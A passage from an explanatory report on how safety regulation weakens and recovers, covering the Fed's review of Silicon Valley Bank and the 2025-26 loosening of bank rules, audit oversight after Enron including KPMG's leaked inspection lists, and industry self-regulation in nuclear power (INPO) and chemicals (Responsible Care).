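That caution was justified. Barr's team calculated that SVB would have fallen short of the pre-2019 requirement for easily sold assets by the end of 2022. But the stress tests of the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, so they might well have missed a bank in danger from rising rates. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the real third cause of the failure was inflation and the Fed's own rate increases, not the 2018 law.

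Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, hired a consulting firm, Starling, to examine SVB's failure again. In its first findings, in September 2026, Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. Bowman said that the 2018 law had not caused the delays (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). In testimony published on 30 November, she described further findings that staff had taken substantial action but had not solved the problems, because authority was split between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks.

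Neither investigation was independent. Barr was judging the work of a predecessor whose approach he had rejected, and Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes. Senators wrote in a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026) that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Quarles. The Fed did not release Starling's full report with the September findings, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

The two sets of findings also conflict less than they appear to in the political debate. Starling concluded that the law did not make supervisors slow. Barr argued that SVB had to meet lower capital and liquidity requirements and so was weaker when the run began. Both can be true, because even if supervisors had every power they needed and failed to use it, more capital and liquidity would have left more room for their mistakes.

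SVB's executives have so far faced little punishment. On the third anniversary of the bank's collapse, two senior Democrats complained that the Fed had still not held the executives accountable (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Waters Press Fed Vice Chair Bowman*, 2026).

### Looser capital and supervision in 2025 and 2026

In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16 per cent to complete Basel III. Banks campaigned hard against the plan. A 2024 version reduced the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). New proposals in March 2026 rescinded the 2023 plan, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which supports the change. The new proposals were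 still not final on 1 December, and Bowman's testimony that day included no new estimate of how much they would change total capital.

The Federal Reserve has also changed how it supervises banks. In October 2025 it published principles that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from procedural faults. It has cut its supervision division by about 30 per cent. Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the bank size at which tougher standards begin.

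On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to change the stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's projected loss rises from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, its buffer will be based on 3 per cent in the first year, and on 4 per cent the next year only if that year's test also projects a 4 per cent loss. Averaging also delays reductions, so the buffer will respond more slowly but won't necessarily be smaller.

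The Fed will also publish its stress-test models and scenarios every year for comment. Bowman supports the change because outsiders may find errors in them. But a bank that knows the models and scenarios in advance can arrange its holdings to do well on the test without becoming safer, much as drug factories can tidy up before an announced FDA inspection.

There are reasons to loosen bank rules besides saving banks money. Bowman (2026) said in June testimony, *Supervision and regulation*, that many outstanding supervisory findings concerned paperwork and distracted both banks and examiners from real dangers. Fixed dollar thresholds also bring more small banks under stricter rules as the economy grows. Banks' share of new mortgages fell from about 60 per cent in 2008 to 35 per cent in 2023, as business moved to lenders that do not face comparable standards. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame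 rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the revised capital rules to bring some of that business back.

The shift of mortgages from banks to other lenders is the most serious of these points, because a rule that drives risk out of banks has not removed it. However, capital rules are only one possible reason for the shift, and it affected the two norms differently. Nonbank lenders must still check borrowers' income, because the ability-to-repay rule covers lenders of every kind, but they are not subject to the bank capital rules.

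In a July 2026 speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman took SVB's 31 findings as evidence that "more findings do not equal better supervision", but they could equally show that findings need to carry penalties. Cutting the number of findings helps only if examiners act on the ones that remain. The Fed has taken a step toward this by requiring examination teams to report every month on matters where they were unsure whether to act. It is doing so with far fewer staff, and the harm from that may take years to appear, as it did at MSHA.

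### Coffee's regulatory cycle

The law professor John Coffee predicted much of this. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), he summarises his argument that financial regulation follows a "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis lets a determined politician pass a reform that the industry would normally block. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back.

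The cycle arises because the public loses interest in the rules but banks do not. Preventing a crisis benefits everyone only a little, so it has few dedicated supporters. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because limiting risk can also reduce lending and employment. By the 2018 rollback, Coffee (2018) thought the retreat had come much faster than after earlier crises. He considered stress testing perhaps the most useful part of Dodd-Frank, and noted that Congress had predictably weakened it.

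| Year | Change in US rules or supervision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III agreement | Tighter |
| 2014 | Ability-to-repay rule takes effect | Tighter |
| 2014 | Regulators exempt qualified mortgages from the 5% risk requirement | Looser |
| 2018–19 | Congress and the Fed ease standards for mid-sized banks | Looser |
| 2023 | Regulators propose a 16% rise in capital after SVB | Tighter, never adopted |
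| 2024 | Regulators scale the proposal back | Tighter, never adopted |
| 2025–26 | Fed cuts supervision staff and revises stress tests; regulators drop the 2023 plan | Looser |

Most of the record fits this account, especially the years after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Regulators proposed tighter rules, weakened them and withdrew them within three years, before any had taken effect. The bank's failure frightened people for a few weeks, but it did not put millions out of work as the 2008 crisis had, so it may have been too small to sustain a reform.

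However, Coffee's theory does not say how long each phase should last, so a rule that survives for ten years is not evidence against it, because the rule could still be weakened later. Elections also explain some of the changes in policy at least as well as fading public attention does. Barr began reviewing capital requirements in 2022, before SVB failed, and policy changed direction again when Bowman replaced him. Coffee would need a way to distinguish a public that has forgotten from one that has voted for a different policy.

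Coffee also tends to treat loosening as a loss. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues the reverse in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She wants financial laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and she wants regulators to experiment, so that they can measure and correct their mistakes. The mortgage figures and the outdated thresholds show that she has a point. But a review is useful only if it can also lead to stricter rules, and the changes since 2025 have mostly loosened them.

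The cycle describes rules better than banks' behavior. Capital ratios stayed high after the 2018 law, which kept the core duty to check a borrower's income. By the definition of recovery used for the other industries, lending checks and capital at the largest banks had recovered and still looked sound in the mid-2020s, roughly 15 years after the crisis. Supervision of mid-sized banks had weakened again by 2023. Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul* reported that the largest banks passed the stress test again in June 2026, but the newest changes had not yet had time to affect them.

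### Experiments on bankers' honesty

Banks may have become safer only because the rules changed. If so, they would probably become less safe again if the rules were removed. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment that bears on whether attitudes had changed too. The researchers recruited about 200 bank employees, 128 of them from one large international bank. Each person tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, which gave participants a reason to lie. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but if everyone in a large group reported honestly, close to 50 per cent of the tosses should be wins.

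Before tossing, some of the employees answered questions about their work at the bank and the others about everyday life. At the large bank, those who had been thinking about everyday life reported 51.6 per cent wins, which is close to honest, while those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2 per cent. Cohn and colleagues reported that employees in other industries did not become more dishonest when reminded of their work. They concluded that the culture of banking, rather than the character of the people who choose it, was weakening honesty.

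Later results were mixed. In 2019 a team led by Zoe Rahwan published a similar experiment with 768 bank employees, mostly in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Some of them cheated, but thinking about banking did not significantly increase cheating. Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks with a healthy culture may be more willing to let researchers in, which would hide the effect. That is possible, but the same concern applies to their own study, since one bank supplied most of their subjects. The safest reading is that some banks have had a culture that encourages dishonesty and others have not.

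None of these experiments can show whether banking culture recovered after 2008. Nobody ran the test on the same banks before the crisis, and lying about a coin toss for $20 is very different from approving a mortgage without checking the borrower's income.

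## Company auditing after Enron

Investors and lenders judge a company largely by its accounts, but the company's managers write them. A US company that sells shares to the public must therefore hire an outside auditor. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, confirms bank balances, checks some of the goods in the warehouse and questions estimates, such as how many customers will pay what they owe. It then signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. The safety norm is that an auditor does not sign until it has the evidence for its opinion.

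The weak point in company auditing is that the company being audited pays for the audit. Managers who dislike a strict auditor can look for another. Investors would benefit from strictness, but they cannot see the auditor's work, and a careful audit usually produces the same page of standard wording as a careless one.

A large audit firm earns only a tiny part of its revenue from any one client, so concern for its reputation should keep it honest. But the career of the partner in charge of a big client may depend mostly on that client, which can give the partner reason to make concessions that are against the firm's interest.

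### Consulting fees and Enron

During the 1980s and 1990s, the largest audit firms built consulting businesses and sold much of the work to companies they audited. An auditor who refused to approve a company's accounts risked losing the consulting contract as well as the audit. Lawsuits also became less of a threat after the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors could not sue people who had only aided a fraud, and Congress limited auditors' share of damages in 1995.

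In 2000 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, proposed barring accounting firms from most consulting for companies they audited. The firms and their allies in Congress fought the plan, and the SEC settled for narrower limits and a rule that companies disclose what they pay their auditors. The first disclosures, in 2001, showed large companies paying their auditors nearly three times as much for other work as for the audit. Studies reached conflicting results on whether companies that bought more consulting got weaker audits, so the fees are a plausible but unproven cause of erosion.

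Enron, a Houston energy trader, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Enron was hiding debts and inventing profits through partnerships that its finance chief ran. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen whose job was to challenge improper accounting, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off the Enron work.

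In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

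Andersen's rivals took over its clients, so in the short run they gained business from its disgrace. But the whole profession, including those rivals, lost the right to police itself because of the scandal.

### Firms reviewing each other

The auditing profession set up its own system of peer review in response to a 1978 proposal in Congress for a regulator much like the one that exists today (Lennox and Pittman 2010). Every three years, each firm that audited public companies had another firm review its work. The firm under review usually chose and paid its reviewer, which created the same conflict of interest that auditors have with their clients. The large firms also reviewed one another, so a firm that gave a harsh review could expect one in return.

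A separate body, the Public Oversight Board, oversaw the reviews, but the profession funded it and it could not punish anyone. In 2000, when the board began examining whether firms complied with independence rules, the profession's main association refused to pay for the work.

No large accounting firm ever failed a peer review. About a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche had reviewed it favourably. A review covers only a sample of audits and tests a firm's general procedures, so Deloitte may have been right about most of Andersen's audits. But the SEC had fined Andersen $7 million months earlier for approving false accounts at Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. A favourable review gave investors very little evidence of whether Andersen would stand up to a large client.

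It was still not obvious that a government inspector would do better than reviewers from rival firms, who at least know how to audit. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) point out in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that a public regulator may lack resources, give in to political pressure or come to serve the firms it oversees.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted in June 2002 that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously the next month. The Act replaced peer review of public company audits with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget. Its funding comes from a compulsory fee, paid mostly by public companies, so the audit firms cannot withhold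 it. The PCAOB can fine firms and bar them from auditing public companies.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the faults its inspectors find in individual audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which gives the firm a reason to act but keeps investors from learning about them.

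The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. They can still sell tax advice if a committee of the company's independent directors approves. The same committee, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor, and the lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. The company still pays the auditor, so these rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it.

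The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts personally, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify false ones. This makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, although a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the provision. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls (its safeguards against errors and fraud in the accounts). At larger companies, the auditor must give an opinion on those controls too.

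### Evidence that inspections improved audits

After 2005, auditors reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls less and less often. Controls might have been improving, but the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems. From 2010, PCAOB inspectors examined this part of the audit more closely. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) tested whether auditors responded. Using control reports for fiscal years 2010 to 2013, it compared each audit firm with its own usual record, adjusting for changes that affected every firm in a given year.

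Audit firms that had received worse inspection results later issued more adverse opinions on their clients' internal controls. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0 per cent after an inspection report with few deficiencies (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 per cent after one with many (the 90th).

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors issued more adverse opinions simply to please the inspectors. Auditors became more likely to issue them to clients whose accounts contained serious errors. Inspectors criticised how auditors had tested controls, but never criticised them for not issuing an adverse opinion. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, although the rise was statistically significant only at firms inspected annually.

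The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure within the United States because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits public companies. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses foreign auditors instead. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States often use auditors from home, and some governments barred PCAOB inspectors from entering. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more control weaknesses than auditors in countries that barred inspectors, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Those countries may have differed in other ways, but the two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began, which makes inspection the likelier explanation. The benefit also appeared in countries that had their own audit regulator.

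Gipper and his co-authors tested whether PCAOB inspections made investors trust companies' profit figures more. If they did, share prices should move further when profits are unexpectedly high or low. The PCAOB began inspecting different groups of auditors at different times between 2003 and 2006, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors had not. For clients of the large US firms, the response to earnings news rose by almost 20 per cent, so a surprise that had previously moved a share price by 2 per cent would now move it by nearly 2.4 per cent. The effect was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to reassure investors regardless of inspections.

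The result shows that investors trusted the new system, but not necessarily that auditing improved. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that this trust helped companies raise money. When a foreign auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4 per cent of their assets, or $14 million for a company with assets of $1 billion.

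Clients do little to punish a bad auditor, though. DeFond and Lennox cite Lennox and Pittman's finding that US audit firms lost no significant market share after unfavourable inspection reports. Auditors instead face pressure from their own firms, where a bad inspection hurts their pay and promotion prospects, and from the PCAOB, which can impose penalties. If that is right, auditing is closer to the version of the earlier model in which the norm holds only while somebody enforces it.

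### The share of audits with deficiencies

The most widely quoted measure of audit quality is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Across all inspected firms, it rose from 29 per cent in 2020 to 34 per cent in 2021 and 40 per cent in 2022, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Issues Spotlight on 2022 Staff Inspection Observations* (2023). It peaked at 46 per cent in 2023, then halved over the next two years. The table combines figures from PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) with later ones from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC)) audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the US stock market.

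| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms with annual inspections, outside global networks | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms, outside global networks | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected audits | 46% | 38% | 23% |

PCAOB staff linked the earlier rise to the pandemic. They credited the 2024 improvement to more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision.

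These percentages are probably higher than the true rate across all audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky and concentrate on the most difficult parts of each one. The mix of inspected firms also changes from year to year, since most of the smaller ones are inspected only once every three years. Inspectors can also become stricter or more lenient.

A deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, but the accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, analysed 4,668 inspected audits by the largest US firms from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found deficiencies in 1,451 of them, or 31 per cent, but only 37 led to a major correction of the accounts. An article published by the directors' association NACD reports these figures and concludes that inspections confirmed the auditors' opinions 99 per cent of the time.

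The absence of a correction to a company's accounts shows only that nobody has found a reason to make one. Audit inspectors don't redo the audit, and in most cases they can't tell whether the accounts contain a serious error. Enron's accounts for 1997 went uncorrected for years.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

A firm that knows which audits inspectors will choose can improve its inspection results without auditing any better. KPMG had been getting roughly twice as many criticisms from inspectors as its competitors, and from 2015 it hired people from the PCAOB who brought confidential inspection plans with them. A PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG passed on later lists. Senior partners had staff use this information to review audits that inspectors were about to examine.

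Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, of which 300 are deficient, and inspectors choose 50 with the same proportion of problems. They would normally find 15 deficient audits, or 30 per cent. If the firm sees the list of chosen audits before the inspection and repairs 10 of the 15, its published deficiency rate falls to 10 per cent, while the rate across all 1,000 audits falls only to 29 per cent.

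In early 2017 a KPMG partner heard about a leaked list and reported it, and the firm told the authorities and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because its auditors had also cheated on internal training tests. The fine did not threaten the firm's survival. A Big Four firm is hard to punish severely because Andersen's collapse left only four firms able to audit the largest companies, and losing another would have left some of those companies with almost no choice of auditor.

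A milder form of the practice occurs without leaked information when audit firms inspect their own work. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams can often predict which audits their firm will check. They put extra effort into those audits and, after a favourable rating, go back to working as before. After an unfavourable rating, they put more effort into the client's later audits, so the inspections still do some good.

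### Attempts to shrink or redirect the PCAOB

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies overlapped and that companies were paying for an unnecessary second regulator. Opponents replied that the SEC would have to rebuild a specialist inspectorate, and that inspectors would lose funding that did not depend on Congress. The Senate removed the provision from the bill.

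The PCAOB survived, but the SEC forced out its chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 and later replaced all but one of its members. Its budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant, and the fee that funds it dropped by 18.4 per cent to $306 million.

Enforcement also declined. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and that most of the 37 were complete before Williams left. Penalties halved to $17.6 million. Part of that drop reflects an unusually severe 2024, since JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that the 2025 total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024.

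The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, has made changing the inspections his first priority. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he wants inspectors to draw on each firm's own assessment of which clients and accounts are risky, and that this could let them examine more audits. Critics had long complained that the old approach produced paperwork rather than better audits. The PCAOB had previously insisted that firms could not influence its selections. Firms know their clients better than an inspector can, but a firm that helps identify the risky audits gains some of the advantage that KPMG obtained from the leaked lists.

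Deficiencies fell sharply during these changes, and people disagree about why. The firms credit their own spending. EY's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 per cent in a year, and the firm told Ho and Flook (*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026) that this was a direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four's audits improved as much as their 2025 inspection results suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, not 8. The number of deficient audits fell from about 50 in 255 to 20 in 256, far too large a change to be chance. The PCAOB also approved the four firms' reports over nine weeks, whereas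 the year before it had dated them all the same day. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the PCAOB's new members, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. He quotes a law firm's advice to auditors that "there has never been a better time" to challenge findings.

He admits this is speculation. Rates also fell steeply at smaller US firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. They rose slightly at foreign members of the global networks, which would be odd if inspectors had become more lenient everywhere. Neither fact rules out intervention on behalf of particular firms. Logothetis has said the PCAOB is studying what caused the improvement.

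The law keeps draft inspection reports secret, but an audit firm may show its own drafts to the directors of the companies it audits. Kramer urges those directors to ask which findings in the draft are missing from the final version, and why. If auditors have become less careful, the first public sign may be a rise in corrected accounts, which could take years to appear.

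## Industry-run safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

Before Enron, audit firms reviewed each other's work, and no large firm ever failed a review. American nuclear power companies also inspect one another, and chemical companies have shared a safety programme since the late 1980s. Each industry chose to regulate itself after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of all the others. The nuclear programme seems to have worked much better, though the evidence for that is weaker than the programme's admirers suggest.

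### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misread the situation because their instruments were misleading. They thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but people nearby received only small doses of radiation.

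Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities rarely told each other about safety problems. Officials interviewed by Joseph Rees for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, recalled that each company kept to itself. The industry was therefore mostly building a new norm of learning from each other's mistakes, not restoring an old one.

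A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny called for stricter federal regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### How INPO works

INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from members' fees. Its board consists of utility chief executives, so the companies it judges also run it. INPO describes its methods in its own part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

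The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates each nuclear plant about every two years. At larger plants, a team of roughly 18 to 25 people examines everything from maintenance to management and watches control room crews handle simulated emergencies. The reviewers, many of whom work at other utilities, compare the plant with standards that often go beyond what the law requires. INPO then gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5.

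INPO shares its grades with other utilities but not with the public. At its annual conference, its president has traditionally gathered the chief executives in a private room and shown them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had that grade and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5, the grade that leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

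Plants with bad grades also pay more for insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and uses INPO's reports when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would probably lose this insurance, and none has tried to leave.

If a member ignores INPO, it can appeal to the company's chief executive, then to the board, and then suspend the company's membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility has not reported.

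Secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes to reviewers from other companies. But people living near a plant cannot find out its grade, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO grades strictly. Much of the public information about INPO comes from INPO itself or from people who have worked with it.

Nuclear operators also have a financial reason to cooperate. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. INPO's budget works out at about $1.2 million a year for each of the roughly 95 US reactors. The fees would pay for themselves if INPO prevented one shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years. Meeting INPO's standards costs utilities far more than the fees, but some of that spending also keeps reactors running.

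### The Peach Bottom shutdown

According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some member utilities challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power. The hardest early test of INPO's authority came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric.

In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, with a violation. INPO sent more inspectors and letters and met the company's managers, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

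INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the Peach Bottom plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. When the plant's operator submitted a plan for restarting the reactors, an INPO panel of industry executives condemned it as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988, and the reactors stayed shut for more than two years.

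INPO pressed Peach Bottom's operator for 27 months with little result. The company gave way only when it could no longer sell electricity from the plant, though people in the industry took this as proof of INPO's power. The NRC had the legal power to close the plant, while INPO had the standing to tell the company's directors that their managers were not good enough. That criticism was harder to dismiss from other utilities than from a government agency.

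INPO has sometimes got companies to act without an NRC order. In its first 15 years it persuaded some to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Those companies knew that the NRC could force them to do the same.

### Fewer shutdowns, and corrosion at Davis-Besse

A reactor shuts down automatically when its instruments detect a possible safety problem, so frequent shutdowns suggest poor maintenance or operation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, reported that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows the average falling from 0.64 per reactor in fiscal year 1999 to 0.29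 in 2008, or about 30 shutdowns across 104 reactors.

INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement in safety. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities wanted their reactors to run for longer because shutdowns are expensive. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot measure its effect by comparing members with non-members.

The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is also weaker evidence than it seems. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If each reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of no serious accidents over that period.

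In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of an American football in the lid of the pressure vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure.

The plant's staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid for years without removing them all or finding the leak. They had also been replacing air filters unusually often because rust kept clogging them. The case fits normalization of deviance better than the fraud at Upper Big Branch or Ranbaxy does, because people came to treat the deposits as a routine nuisance. But the company also gave the NRC misleading information about its inspections of the lid.

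The NRC did not prevent the damage either. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year and check for cracked nozzles, but the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision.

The corrosion at Davis-Besse did not show up in the shutdown figures either. The average for fiscal year 2002 was 0.44 shutdowns per reactor, the lowest of the four years since 1999. Shutdowns reveal faults that interrupt production, but the corrosion had grown for years while the reactor kept running.

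Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years, and its owner, FirstEnergy, paid more than $33 million in penalties and settlements. In 2003 INPO began special reviews of leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type, and in November 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Shutdowns across the industry jumped to an average of 0.75 per reactor in fiscal year 2003, the highest in the ten years to 2008, but by 2008 they had fallen well below the 2002 level. Davis-Besse therefore looks more like a serious lapse at one plant that both overseers missed than a general relapse, though similar damage elsewhere might not have shown up in the shutdown figures.

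### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not protect its reputation by itself.

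Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the late 1980s and required all members to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours.

The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

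Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

In 1996 the association added reviews by other companies, but these did not check whether plants were obeying the law. Campaigners tested the programme's promise of openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 facilities and asking nine questions about their policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

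### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the data on toxic emissions that companies must report to the federal government. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect for its size and line of business.

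After adjusting for line of business, companies in Responsible Care polluted more than non-members. They improved no faster, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. A stricter comparison of each company with its own past found no significant effect, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for detecting one. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had contributed nothing.

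Michael Lenox credited the chemical industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry's trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

A fair comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those with the worst pollution problems are the most eager to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

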